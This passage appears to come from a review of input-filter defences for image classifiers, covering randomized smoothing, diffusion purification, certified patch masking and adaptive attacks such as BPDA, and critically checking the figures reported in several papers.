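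A denoiser fitted to one classifier also worked with related ones. When Salman and colleagues treated ResNet-50 as a black box and trained the denoiser on a smaller ResNet, they certified 31% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% when they trained it on ResNet-50 itself. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where they certified 45% of images at a radius of 0.25 after training the denoiser on surrogate classifiers and 56% after training it on the real one.

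Salman and colleagues also tried the method on image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are not public. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they sent 100 noisy copies through the denoiser and counted the service's top label for each copy as a vote. Certified accuracy was higher with a denoiser than without one on all four services. This is good evidence that a denoiser can be attached to an existing classifier, but the certified radii were necessarily small because the researchers limited the number of copies to save money. With s = 0.25, even 100 unanimous votes give a radius of only about 0.38 at 99.9% confidence.

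### Certification with an off-the-shelf diffusion model

Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used a public diffusion model and BEiT, a large classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, without training either. A diffusion model can already denoise at many noise levels, so they only had to find the level that matches s, which is where s² = (1 − α)/α in the notation used for DiffPure.

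DiffPure denoises in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues used one. A single step gave blurry images that were mostly faithful to the original. The full process gave sharper images with invented details, and the classifier recognised them less often. The fresh noise added at each step is a likely cause, because a deterministic sampler with 18 steps did better than the single step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses the same diffusion model and a BEiT classifier, also reports that extra denoising steps add noise and therefore variance.

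Carlini and colleagues obtained these results on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Noise s | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% was 14 points above the best earlier result by any method, including those that trained special classifiers. But comparisons between papers usually take the best figure for each radius across several noise levels, and an operator has to choose one level. A system that can certify any inputs at a radius of 2.0 has clean accuracy nearly 29 points below that of BEiT alone.

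The share of images that could be certified also depended on the classifier. With the same diffusion model on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% of images at a radius of 0.5 for a Wide-ResNet and 63.0% for a vision transformer pretrained on more data. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images raised its figure to 63.8%. The same proof applied in all three cases, but the classifiers differed in how well they classified imperfectly denoised images.

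### Certified results since 2025

When a denoiser misestimates the noise in an image, the classifier receives an image unlike its training data. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They searched for noise that made the denoised image especially hard to classify, then fine-tuned the classifier on such images without changing the diffusion model.

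| ImageNet system | Base model trained for the defence | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-50 | yes | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, black-box ResNet-50 | no | 31% | 12% | not given | not given |
| Carlini and colleagues, BEiT large | no | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, BEiT-v2 base | no | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
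| Hedayatnia and colleagues, BEiT-v2 base | yes | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

These are the best figures for each radius, so a row can combine several noise levels. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their percentages has a standard error of up to 5 points. Their 74% at a radius of 0.5 is therefore not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues got from a larger classifier without any retraining. At a radius of 3.0, the difference is much larger, 29% against 13%. Plug-in filters perform fairly close to methods that change the base model at small radii, but large radii still seem to require such changes.

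A noise level that suits small radii is poor for large ones, so in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) vary the noise by image. They train a second model, the noise selector, to choose the level, and smooth it too so that a small perturbation can't change its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the noise level stays fixed and the radius within which the label does. They report gains over earlier work of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, they report about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. But they train the selector on the radii that one classifier achieves, so a new classifier may need a new selector.

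### What the radius covers and what it costs

A radius of 0.5 is small for a photograph. If every value in a 224-by-224 colour image changes by the same amount, this radius covers a change of about a third of 1/255 per value, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. Even a radius of 3.0 covers a change of just under 2/255 per value, about half the usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet.

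A certificate for one norm therefore gives little assurance against an attack of the same numerical size in another norm. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares L2 certificates with L-infinity attacks of equal numerical size and warns that the certificate doesn't cover the full set of those attacks. Other kinds of noise can give guarantees in other norms, and Salman and colleagues point out that their method would work with such noise if the denoisers were trained on it.

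Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Returning a label without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave the right class with a lead too small for the vote to confirm. The certificate rules out a wrong label in that case, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will answer.

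Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation by relying more on the base model. *RRISE* trains a surrogate to predict how the votes would fall and calibrates its predictions to give radii that hold with high probability. The surrogate depends on f because the votes do. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the model near the input. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast and at least 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3.0 (the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, a proof based on the approximation applies to the real network only if the difference between the two is bounded.

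Some models can be certified without a vote. If a bound K limits how fast a model's score can change with its input, dividing the score's margin by K gives a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such models, reports that this takes a single run of the model. For ordinary networks, the computable K is usually so large that the radius is tiny. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep K small with a special architecture, which they scaled to between one and two billion parameters. Their guarantee involves no randomness, but it can't be added to an existing model by putting a filter in front.

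### Certified masking against stickers

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change a small region of an image by any amount. Turning a 5-by-5 patch from black to white is a change with an L2 length of about 8.7, far beyond any radius in the tables above. *PatchCleanser* (2021), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, describes a wrapper that defends against patches. It also works with any image classifier, but it covers the suspicious region instead of adding noise.

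The wrapper uses a set of masks large enough and close enough together that at least one fully covers the patch, wherever it is. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels for a 5-by-5 patch on a 32-by-32 image. The system then works as follows:

1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
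2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second mask.
3. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, return it. Otherwise, return the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier gives the right label to the clean image under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask, M, hides it completely, so the classifier still gives the right label under M, with or without a second mask. A wrong minority label fails step 3, because adding M as the second mask restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, M is in the minority and its label passes step 3. The system therefore gives the right label whatever the patch looks like and whatever the attacker knows.

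On ImageNet, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Traffic signs were much harder. Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of signs with a small convolutional network and 4.8% with a ResNet-50, both trained normally. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. PatchCleanser even lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy against actual patches from 76.6% to 74.6%. Training the ResNet-50 on masked signs raised its certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% and its accuracy against patches to 85.7%. They used 2,000 test images and trained each model once, but the rise in certified accuracy is too large to put down to chance. As with randomized smoothing, the proof applied to an unmodified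 classifier, but the classifier had to be retrained before the certificate was useful.

The guarantee also requires a limit on the patch size. The defender chooses the masks in advance, and the proof doesn't cover a patch too large for any of them, or two patches that no single mask covers. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) offers a defence that doesn't require the patch size, but its evidence is tests against attacks, not a certificate. The traffic-sign system needs up to 666 model calls for each image, one for every mask and pair of masks. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation so that it grows only linearly with the number of masks, but leaves unknown patch sizes to future work.

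PatchCleanser's certificate also covers only clean images whose correct labels are known. Operators can use it to measure how often the system would withstand a patch on test data, but not to determine whether the system's answer is safe for a particular incoming image, which may already have a patch on it. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can certify recovery for such images after deployment.

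### When the output is not a label

Both wrappers depend on comparing answers, which is easy when the answers are class labels. But a vision-language model may describe 100 noisy copies of a photograph in 100 different sentences, so no answer wins the vote. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a classifier that sorts each response into a category, such as harmful or harmless, or one of a robot's possible commands, and then take the vote over categories. They calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual can be enough, with only a slightly weaker certificate.

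The theory requires a bound on the error rate of that further classifier, so the guarantee depends on a second model as well as the noise. The guarantee also covers only the response's category, so a perturbation can change every word of a response certified as "harmless", including its factual claims, as long as the result still counts as harmless.

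## Whether one filter works with different model architectures

Most filters have no proof like the one for randomized smoothing, so only experiments can show whether a filter that helps one architecture also helps another.

If a filter works in front of several classifiers that were not trained on filtered images (a plug-in experiment), that is direct evidence that the filter is general. In a co-trained experiment, each classifier is trained on filtered images, so a good result shows only that the training recipe works for several architectures.

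### Six simple filters and three classifiers

Mukta and colleagues' test of six simple filters against FGSM is an example of plug-in use. They used three classifiers, ResNet50 (25.6 million parameters), MobileNetV2 (3.4 million) and EfficientNetB0 (5.3 million). The last two are popular on small devices such as phones and cameras. All three classifiers had labelled the 500 images correctly before the attack.

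The table shows the share of successfully attacked images that were classified correctly again after filtering, at ε = 0.001. The last column shows how much accuracy EfficientNetB0 lost on clean images.

| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | Clean cost, EfficientNetB0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits per value | 52.23% | 16.30% | 0.20% | 43.0 points |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.21% | 25.99% | 0.00% | 21.2 points |
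| Strong blur | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% | 36.8 points |
| Median, 5 by 5 | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0.00% | 44.8 points |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.08% | 18.28% | 0.60% | 19.6 points |
| Resize to half and back | 15.71% | 5.51% | 0.40% | 26.6 points |

The best filter for ResNet50 was not the best for MobileNetV2. At larger values of ε, every filter repaired fewer than 9% of MobileNetV2's images. Mukta and colleagues conclude that the three models differ significantly because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The intervals are separate for the 4-bit filter, but those for ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 overlap for JPEG and for blur followed by JPEG, so the gap between these two models depends a lot on the filter.

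The 52.23% matches 246 of the 471 images on which the attack had fooled ResNet50, and the 25.99% matches 118 of 454 for MobileNetV2, so neither figure is robust accuracy, which would count all 500 images. Even if the filters caused no new errors on the other images, the systems would have classified at most 55% and 33% of all 500 correctly.

Across 14 filter settings, EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images fell by 8.2 to 44.8 percentage points, with an average drop of 23.1 (the paper's text gives 24.1). These figures make the filters look somewhat worse than they are, because the model had classified every test image correctly before filtering, so a filter could only introduce errors. Still, the 4-bit filter that did best on ResNet50 lowered EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy by 43 points. Mukta and colleagues don't report the drop in clean accuracy for ResNet50 or MobileNetV2, so an operator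 can't tell whether a 52% recovery rate is worth the loss.

Mukta and colleagues also checked whether the quality of a filtered image predicts protection. Their main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images pixel by pixel and is higher when they are more alike. The rank correlation between PSNR and recovery was −0.31 for ResNet50 and 0.09 for MobileNetV2, and neither was statistically significant. With 14 settings, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.5 in either direction to reach significance, so their claim to have statistically disproved that image quality can stand in for protection is too strong. Still, the practical advice not to judge a filter by image quality is sensible. On ResNet50, JPEG at quality 50 had a PSNR of 38.26 dB and repaired 22% of the images, while the 4-bit filter had a PSNR of 34.36 dB and repaired 52%.

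### Is the architecture responsible?

MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 both use depthwise-separable convolutions. An ordinary convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels in one operation, while a depthwise-separable one processes each channel separately and then mixes them. Mukta and colleagues suggest that this separation concentrates the attack's gradient in a pattern that input filters weaken but don't reverse. They also suggest that skip connections in ResNet50 carry clean coarse information past the disrupted detail. They have not tested either mechanism, and they list an analysis of the gradients as future work.

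Their evidence for an architectural cause is indirect. EfficientNetB0 has more parameters than MobileNetV2 but did worse, so they argue that the number of parameters can't be the explanation. When they varied the strength of the blur over a wide range, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%, while on ResNet50 it rose to a peak. This rules out a badly chosen blur setting as the explanation, but the cause could still be something other than the type of convolution, because the two networks also differ in other ways, such as size and training.

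The argument about parameters depends on the EfficientNetB0 results, which there is good reason to doubt. That model's image-similarity score was a constant PSNR of 4.56 dB. This corresponds to a typical error of 59% of the full brightness range, roughly what one gets by comparing a photograph with a black image. A perturbation of 0.001 can't produce an error that large. A constant value this low suggests that the code compared images on different scales. Mukta and colleagues attribute it to internal rescaling, which doesn't explain the score well because PSNR is calculated from two images, without the model. They exclude the score from their comparison of image quality but keep the model's recovery rates.

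If the attacked images also reached the classifier on the wrong scale, they may have been nearly blank. That would explain why the attack succeeded on 100% of images at the smallest ε, why the size of ε made no difference, and why no filter helped. It would also explain why the filters changed the model's answers on clean images but hardly ever on attacked ones. This error is inferred from the published numbers and has not been confirmed.

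The PSNR readings for the other two models suggest a smaller scaling problem. Mukta and colleagues describe pixel values from −1 to 1. On that scale, if software truncates the attacked values to 8-bit integers, ε = 0.01 should give a PSNR of about 44.2 dB. MobileNetV2's reading was 44.18 dB, but ResNet50's was 40.04 dB, which fits a scale from 0 to 1, where the same ε changes each pixel by twice as much. At ε = 0.001, truncation hides the difference, and both models have a reading of 51.16 dB. So the table probably compares perturbations of similar size, but comparisons at larger ε do not.

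The transfer results are also odd, because a perturbation usually works best on the model it was computed for. At every ε, attacks computed on either ResNet50 or MobileNetV2 fooled the other model every time. At ε = 0.001, however, attacks succeeded on only 94.2% and 90.8% of images on the models they were computed for.

The large difference between ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 with the 4-bit filter remains despite these doubts. Showing that depthwise-separable convolutions cause it would require testing several networks that use them and several that don't, all trained in the same way and with the same input scale.

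Mukta and colleagues argue that FGSM is the weakest attack, so any stronger attacker would do even better against these filters. This is right for an attacker who adapts to the filter, but it may not hold for a stronger attack that ignores it, because many small steps can fit a perturbation more tightly to the unfiltered model and make the perturbation easier to disrupt.

### Purifiers moved between classifiers

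Diffusion purifiers have a better record across architectures. Nie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that purification works in a "plug-n-play manner" because the purifier's training doesn't depend on the classifier or the attack. On ImageNet, they put the same diffusion model, at the same noise level, in front of three classifiers and ran AutoAttack on each combined system with perturbations of up to 4/255.

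| Classifier behind DiffPure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 60% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 62% |
| DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 59% |

DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them through attention, so it is built quite differently from the two convolutional networks. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and the differences between the classifiers are barely distinguishable from chance. Later attacks lowered DiffPure's results, but there is no sign here that the purifier works better with one architecture than another.

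On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 78.58% for the smaller of two WideResNets and 80.60% for the larger. Liu and colleagues likewise found a spread of less than 4 points across five CIFAR-10 classifiers with one purifier.

A harder test is to fit a purifier to one classifier and then use it with another. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a purifier from a model that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. They found that a perturbation too faint to see makes the reconstruction much worse, because the model's attention goes to irrelevant patches. Their purifier repeatedly adjusts the incoming image, within a fixed limit, to lower the reconstruction error.

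This basic version doesn't use a classifier. A second version fine-tunes the reconstruction model with a classifier's loss, which improves protection but ties the purifier to that classifier. Dou and colleagues tuned the purifier with WideResNet-28-10, then tested it with WideResNet-70-16 and ResNet-50 without retuning it.

The results below are for CIFAR-10 under a 200-step PGD attack, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. The AMRM-Pure rows use MaskDiT, a diffusion model that learns to fill in masked patches.

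| Purifier | Tuned with | Tested with | Robust, L-infinity 8/255 | Robust, L2 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMRM-Pure | no classifier | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.57% | 64.53% |
| AMRM-Pure | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.13% | 73.57% |
| AMRM-Pure | no classifier | WideResNet-70-16 | 52.07% | 66.55% |
| AMRM-Pure | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 58.37% | 68.55% |
| AMRM-Pure | presumably WideResNet-70-16 | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.94% | 75.50% |
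| AMRM-Pure | WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 | 54.22% | 67.15% |
| DiffPure | no classifier | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.20% | 60.80% |
| DiffPure | no classifier | ResNet-50 | 38.02% | 54.74% |

Dou and colleagues describe this as strong transferability. The transferred purifier beat DiffPure by 8 to 16 points on both new classifiers, but it lost part of the benefit of tuning. On WideResNet-70-16, tuning with that classifier raised robust accuracy by about 12 points under the L-infinity attack, while tuning with the smaller WideResNet raised it by about 6. Under the L2 attack, the gains were 9 and 2 points, respectively.

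The exact loss is uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent L2 results for the tuned purifier with WideResNet-70-16. Its other tables list 69.57%, 73.57% and 75.50%.

The drop from WideResNet-70-16 to ResNet-50 probably has little to do with tuning. Under the L-infinity attack, the tuned purifier lost 4.15 points between those classifiers, and DiffPure, which is not tuned, lost 4.18. ResNet-50 seems to be somewhat easier to attack with either purifier in place. A version of AMRM-Pure built on a simpler masked autoencoder hardly changed, scoring 45.15% on the WideResNet it was tuned with, 44.27% on the larger one and 43.72% on ResNet-50. Tuning had improved that version by only about 5 points, so there was also less improvement to lose when the classifier changed.

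Much stayed the same in this test, since all three classifiers are convolutional networks with residual connections that classify CIFAR-10, and the purifier was trained on images of that kind. Changing the dataset mattered far more than changing the classifier. With WideResNet-28-10, tuned AMRM-Pure had 62.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 29.91% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and is harder even without an attack. Dou and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the purifier on the two new classifiers. On WideResNet-28-10, the tuned purifier lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 96.75% to 93.11%.

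Nie and colleagues and Dou and colleagues tested purifiers with ResNets, WideResNets and a transformer, but not with small depthwise-separable networks, so their results don't show whether a purifier would also do badly with MobileNetV2. Purifiers could plausibly work with more architectures than simple filters do, because a purifier is designed to return an image that looks like the ones the classifier was trained on. A 4-bit or heavily blurred image looks unlike them, and classifiers vary in how well they cope with that.

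### Noise and smoothing with retrained classifiers

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, tested a filter that adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value and then applies a bilateral filter several times. They used it both during training and when the system was running. The first network they tested it on was EfficientNet-B0.

Stalder and colleagues explain the combination geometrically. For a clean image x, a classifier f and a maximum attack length r, some points within distance r of x look unchanged to a person but get the wrong label from f. They call the volume of the region these points form the adversarial volume, V(x), and ask which shape of region would be worst for each defence for a fixed volume.

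1. An idealised filter leaves clean images alone and shrinks any deviation from them. If it halves every deviation, an attacker who needs a perturbation of length 0.6 to reach the classifier has to submit one of length 1.2. With a limit of 1, that attack fails. An attack that needs only 0.4 still works, because 0.8 is within the limit. So the filter fails when the wrong region comes close to x. The cheapest way for it to do so, in volume, is as a thin filament.
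2. Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction. If the wrong region is a filament, almost any random move leaves it. If it is a thick ball around the attacked image, the noisy image may well stay inside. So noise fails against balls.
3. To get past both, the region has to come close to x and also be thick. Reaching x uses up a volume of r(1 − λ)S, where λ is the smallest factor by which the filter shrinks a deviation and S is the cross-section of the thinnest filament that the curvature of the decision boundary allows. Only the rest of V(x) is available for the ball.

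The argument makes it plausible that noise and filtering compensate for each other's weaknesses, but it is less informative about real networks. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that every actual filter changes clean images and describe their conclusions about the shape of adversarial regions as qualitative and untested.

The proof also has to assume that f makes few mistakes far outside the region in which V(x) is defined, because the added noise moves images there. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise has a variance of 0.032, so across 3,072 values it moves an image by about 9.9 units, while the longest L-infinity attack at 8/255 moves it by 1.74. The argument holds f fixed, as in plug-in use, but the experiments train a new f for each version of the filter, so any improvement could come from the geometry or from the training.

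The CIFAR-10 ablation removes one component at a time. The L-infinity attack is 10-step PGD with a budget of 0.03, about 8/255. The averaging attack has the same budget but takes 50 steps and averages gradients over two random draws per step.

| EfficientNet-B0 trained with | Clean | L-infinity attack | Averaging attack | L2 attack, 0.51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
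| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Bilateral filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |
| Noise, then 50 filter passes when running | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% | 65.1% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 70.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 58.6% |

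Under the L-infinity attack, the bilateral filter alone raised robust accuracy by about 1 point and noise alone by about 25. Together they raised it by about 36 points, more than the sum of the separate gains. Stalder and colleagues call this a supralinear gain and found one under four of the five attacks. The exception was the L2 attack, where noise alone already did well.

These results weaken the idea that filters can't help small depthwise-separable networks. After retraining, EfficientNet-B0 gained a lot from noise, with or without smoothing. The bilateral filter and JPEG alone did almost nothing against the L-infinity attack, although they raised accuracy under FGSM from 3.5% to 10.0% and 12.7% respectively. However, the undefended network had only 74.5% clean accuracy on a benchmark where the WideResNet tested by Dou and colleagues had 96.75%.

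The averaging attack cut the combined filter's robust accuracy from 36.5% to 18.9%. Some of that drop may come from the extra steps, but the attack used only two draws per step, while Nie and colleagues used 20, and more draws might have lowered the figure further. Against this attack, fast adversarial training reached 40.3%, compared with 30.8% for the best version of the filter.

Stalder and colleagues also ran a small test on Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the supralinear gain disappeared. Under an L-infinity attack at about 4/255, robust accuracy was 38.2% with noise alone and 37.9% with noise followed by the bilateral filter. Much stronger noise was apparently enough without smoothing. So the best filter changed with the dataset, even within one architecture.

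### The filter with adversarially trained networks

Stalder and colleagues then added the filter to WideResNets during adversarial training. A diffusion model generated many of the training images. The last column shows results for a version of AutoAttack that averages over the filter's randomness. They did not run it on the networks without a filter, which give the same answer every time.

| Network | Synthetic images | Filter | Clean | AutoAttack | Averaging AutoAttack |
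| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 1 million | no | 87.44% | 58.28% | |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 1 million | yes | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | no | 88.96% | 61.60% | |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | yes | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | no | 90.12% | 64.40% | |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | yes | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
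| WideResNet-82-12 | 150 million | no | 93.04% | 71.41% | |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 50 million | yes | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 500 million | no | 93.68% | 73.71% | |

The filter improved the robustness of every network trained with it, with little or no loss of clean accuracy for the smaller ones. The best filtered network reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, 0.6 points above the previous best network in the comparison, WideResNet-94-16, using about 35% as much training computation. The saving in computation is more impressive than the record, because standard AutoAttack gives an advantage to systems with random answers. Under the version that averages over this randomness, the filtered network's accuracy was 73.00%, slightly below that of the larger WideResNet-94-16, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

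The benefit also shrank in the largest network. In the averaging figures, the filter added between 4 and 6.5 points to the smaller networks but 1.6 to WideResNet-82-12, although the filtered version of that network had only a third as many synthetic images as the unfiltered one. Stalder and colleagues suggest that robust accuracy may be approaching a ceiling, or that large networks may learn something like the filter for themselves, in which case the filter mainly speeds up training. If the second explanation is right, the filter helps the strongest models less.

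To check that the filter wasn't just confusing the attacks, Stalder and colleagues designed their own attack, TABPDA. It ignores the noise and computes its gradients on images that have gone through only the bilateral filter, reasoning that the noise averages to zero. The filter still improved robust accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the main budget under every attack in this comparison, including TABPDA. At larger budgets, the filter's advantage grew under the standard attacks but not under TABPDA. They think the extra advantage came from gradient masking, where the filter produces misleading gradients without making the system harder to fool.

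That is an honest test, but TABPDA is weaker than its design suggests. A bilateral filter averages pixels only when their values are similar, so smoothing noisy copies of an image and averaging the results doesn't give the same picture as smoothing the clean image. The difference could be large here, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 and the filter treats differences of more than about 0.1 as edges. TABPDA was also weaker than the ordinary L-infinity attack against an unfiltered network on Imagenet10, where it left 16.1% of images correctly classified, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary attack. A better attack might therefore defeat a filter that withstands TABPDA.

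All of these networks are convolutional. Stalder and colleagues say their theory is not specific to convolutional networks, but they leave vision transformers to future work. Using the filter with a new architecture would also require training again. The filter adds almost no computation, but WideResNet-28-10 took about 7 days to train on four GPUs, and WideResNet-82-12 took about 20 days on eight.

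### Random filters and invariance

An older result seems to conflict with these gains. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that most filters that transform each input at random contain too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. Many researchers had assumed that such filters defeat ordinary attacks and force attackers to average over the randomness.

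Gao and colleagues also describe a trade-off between robustness and invariance. Suppose a random filter t processes images before they reach a classifier f. The classifier is invariant to the filter if f(t(x)) = f(x) for practically every random draw. Operators want this invariance on clean images so that the filter doesn't cause mistakes, and they usually get it by training the classifier on filtered images. But if the invariance extends to attacked images, then f(t(x + δ)) = f(x + δ), so a perturbation δ that fools the classifier alone will also fool it through the filter on practically every draw. Greater invariance therefore makes the filter's randomness less effective against attacks.

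The blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* concludes that randomly altering inputs before they reach a model should not be expected to make the model more robust. Taken literally, this contradicts the results of Stalder and colleagues, whose networks were much more robust with a random filter than without one.

The two results can both be right because they make different comparisons. Gao and colleagues ask what a random filter adds to a classifier already trained to handle its noise. Stalder and colleagues compare a network trained with noise to one trained without it. Training with noise can make f itself harder to fool, so that f(x + δ) is right more often, and that gain would remain even if the filter did nothing when the system is running. Because Stalder and colleagues use each filter in both training and testing, their ablation can't separate the effect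 of training from the effect of the filter in use. Switching the noise off after training and attacking the network without the filter would help separate them.

The gap between results under ordinary and averaging AutoAttack shows roughly how much protection disappears once an attacker allows for the randomness. It was 4.9 points for WideResNet-28-4, 2.2 for the longer-trained WideResNet-28-10 and 1.3 for WideResNet-82-12. The gap may shrink because larger, better-trained networks become more invariant to the noise and more robust in their own right. The filter settings also changed between these networks, so the pattern is only suggestive.

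Invariance can also be useful. Randomized smoothing relies on it, because its certificates are largest when the classifier correctly labels nearly every noisy copy of an image.

A classifier that has never seen a random filter is unlikely to be invariant to it, so the randomness may disrupt attacks but will also cause mistakes on clean images. Training the classifier on filtered images reduces those mistakes, but it also makes the filter less disruptive to attacks and has to be repeated for every model the filter is meant to protect. In conference slides, Gao notes that random filters still make black-box attacks harder and recommends looking for ways to separate robustness from invariance, for instance by making an attacker solve several subproblems whose solutions don't transfer to one another.

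## What happens when the attacker knows the filter

Putting a filter g in front of a classifier f produces another classifier, f(g(x)). An attacker who has both parts can run PGD on the combination as if it were a single network. This is the main objection to general filters, and it applies whatever theory a filter is based on. Against such an attacker, a filter helps only if f(g(x)) is harder to fool than f(x), and some filters make the system easier to fool.

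A filter that reduces pixel values to 3 bits leaves eight levels spaced 1/7 apart. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.40 to 0.43, both values round to 0.43 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises a pixel from 0.49 to 0.52, the values round to 0.43 and 0.57, so a change of 0.03 becomes 0.14. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose to make only the second kind of change, rather than the mix of both that an uninformed attacker makes.

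The attacker's advantage depends on how the perturbation budget is measured. In the weighted-sum model of Goodfellow and colleagues, with weights of equal size and pixel values spread evenly between the rounding levels, rounding leaves the average effect of an L-infinity attack unchanged. Under an L2 budget, the attacker does better by changing only the pixels that are already close to a rounding boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image and an L2 budget of 0.5, the best attack moves about 23% of the values, none by more than 0.033, and the sum changes 3.6 times as much as it would without the filter. A known filter can clearly amplify a perturbation, though the exact factor means little for real networks, which are not weighted sums.

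### Obfuscated gradients, BPDA and EOT

Ordinary PGD would not find these weak spots. A rounding filter is a step function, with zero slope on its flat parts. The gradient of f(g(x)) is then zero too, so PGD doesn't move and the system looks robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can leave an attacker without a usable gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of numerical errors or a step such as rounding. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row, which makes the gradient too small or too large to use by the time it reaches the input. These effects make the perturbations that fool the system harder to find by following the gradient, but do not remove them.

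Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the standard way around shattered gradients. In its simplest form, each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Pass the current image x through the real filter and compute the classifier's loss on g(x).
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to g(x).
3. Change x in the direction of this gradient, as if the filter had returned x unchanged.

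This works when the filter's output stays close to its input, because the filter's slope is then about 1 on average, even if it is zero almost everywhere. In the 3-bit example, suppose the loss would rise if the filter output a higher value for the pixel at 0.49. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA keeps raising the pixel by, say, 0.01 a step. After two steps the pixel is at 0.51 and the filter outputs 0.57.

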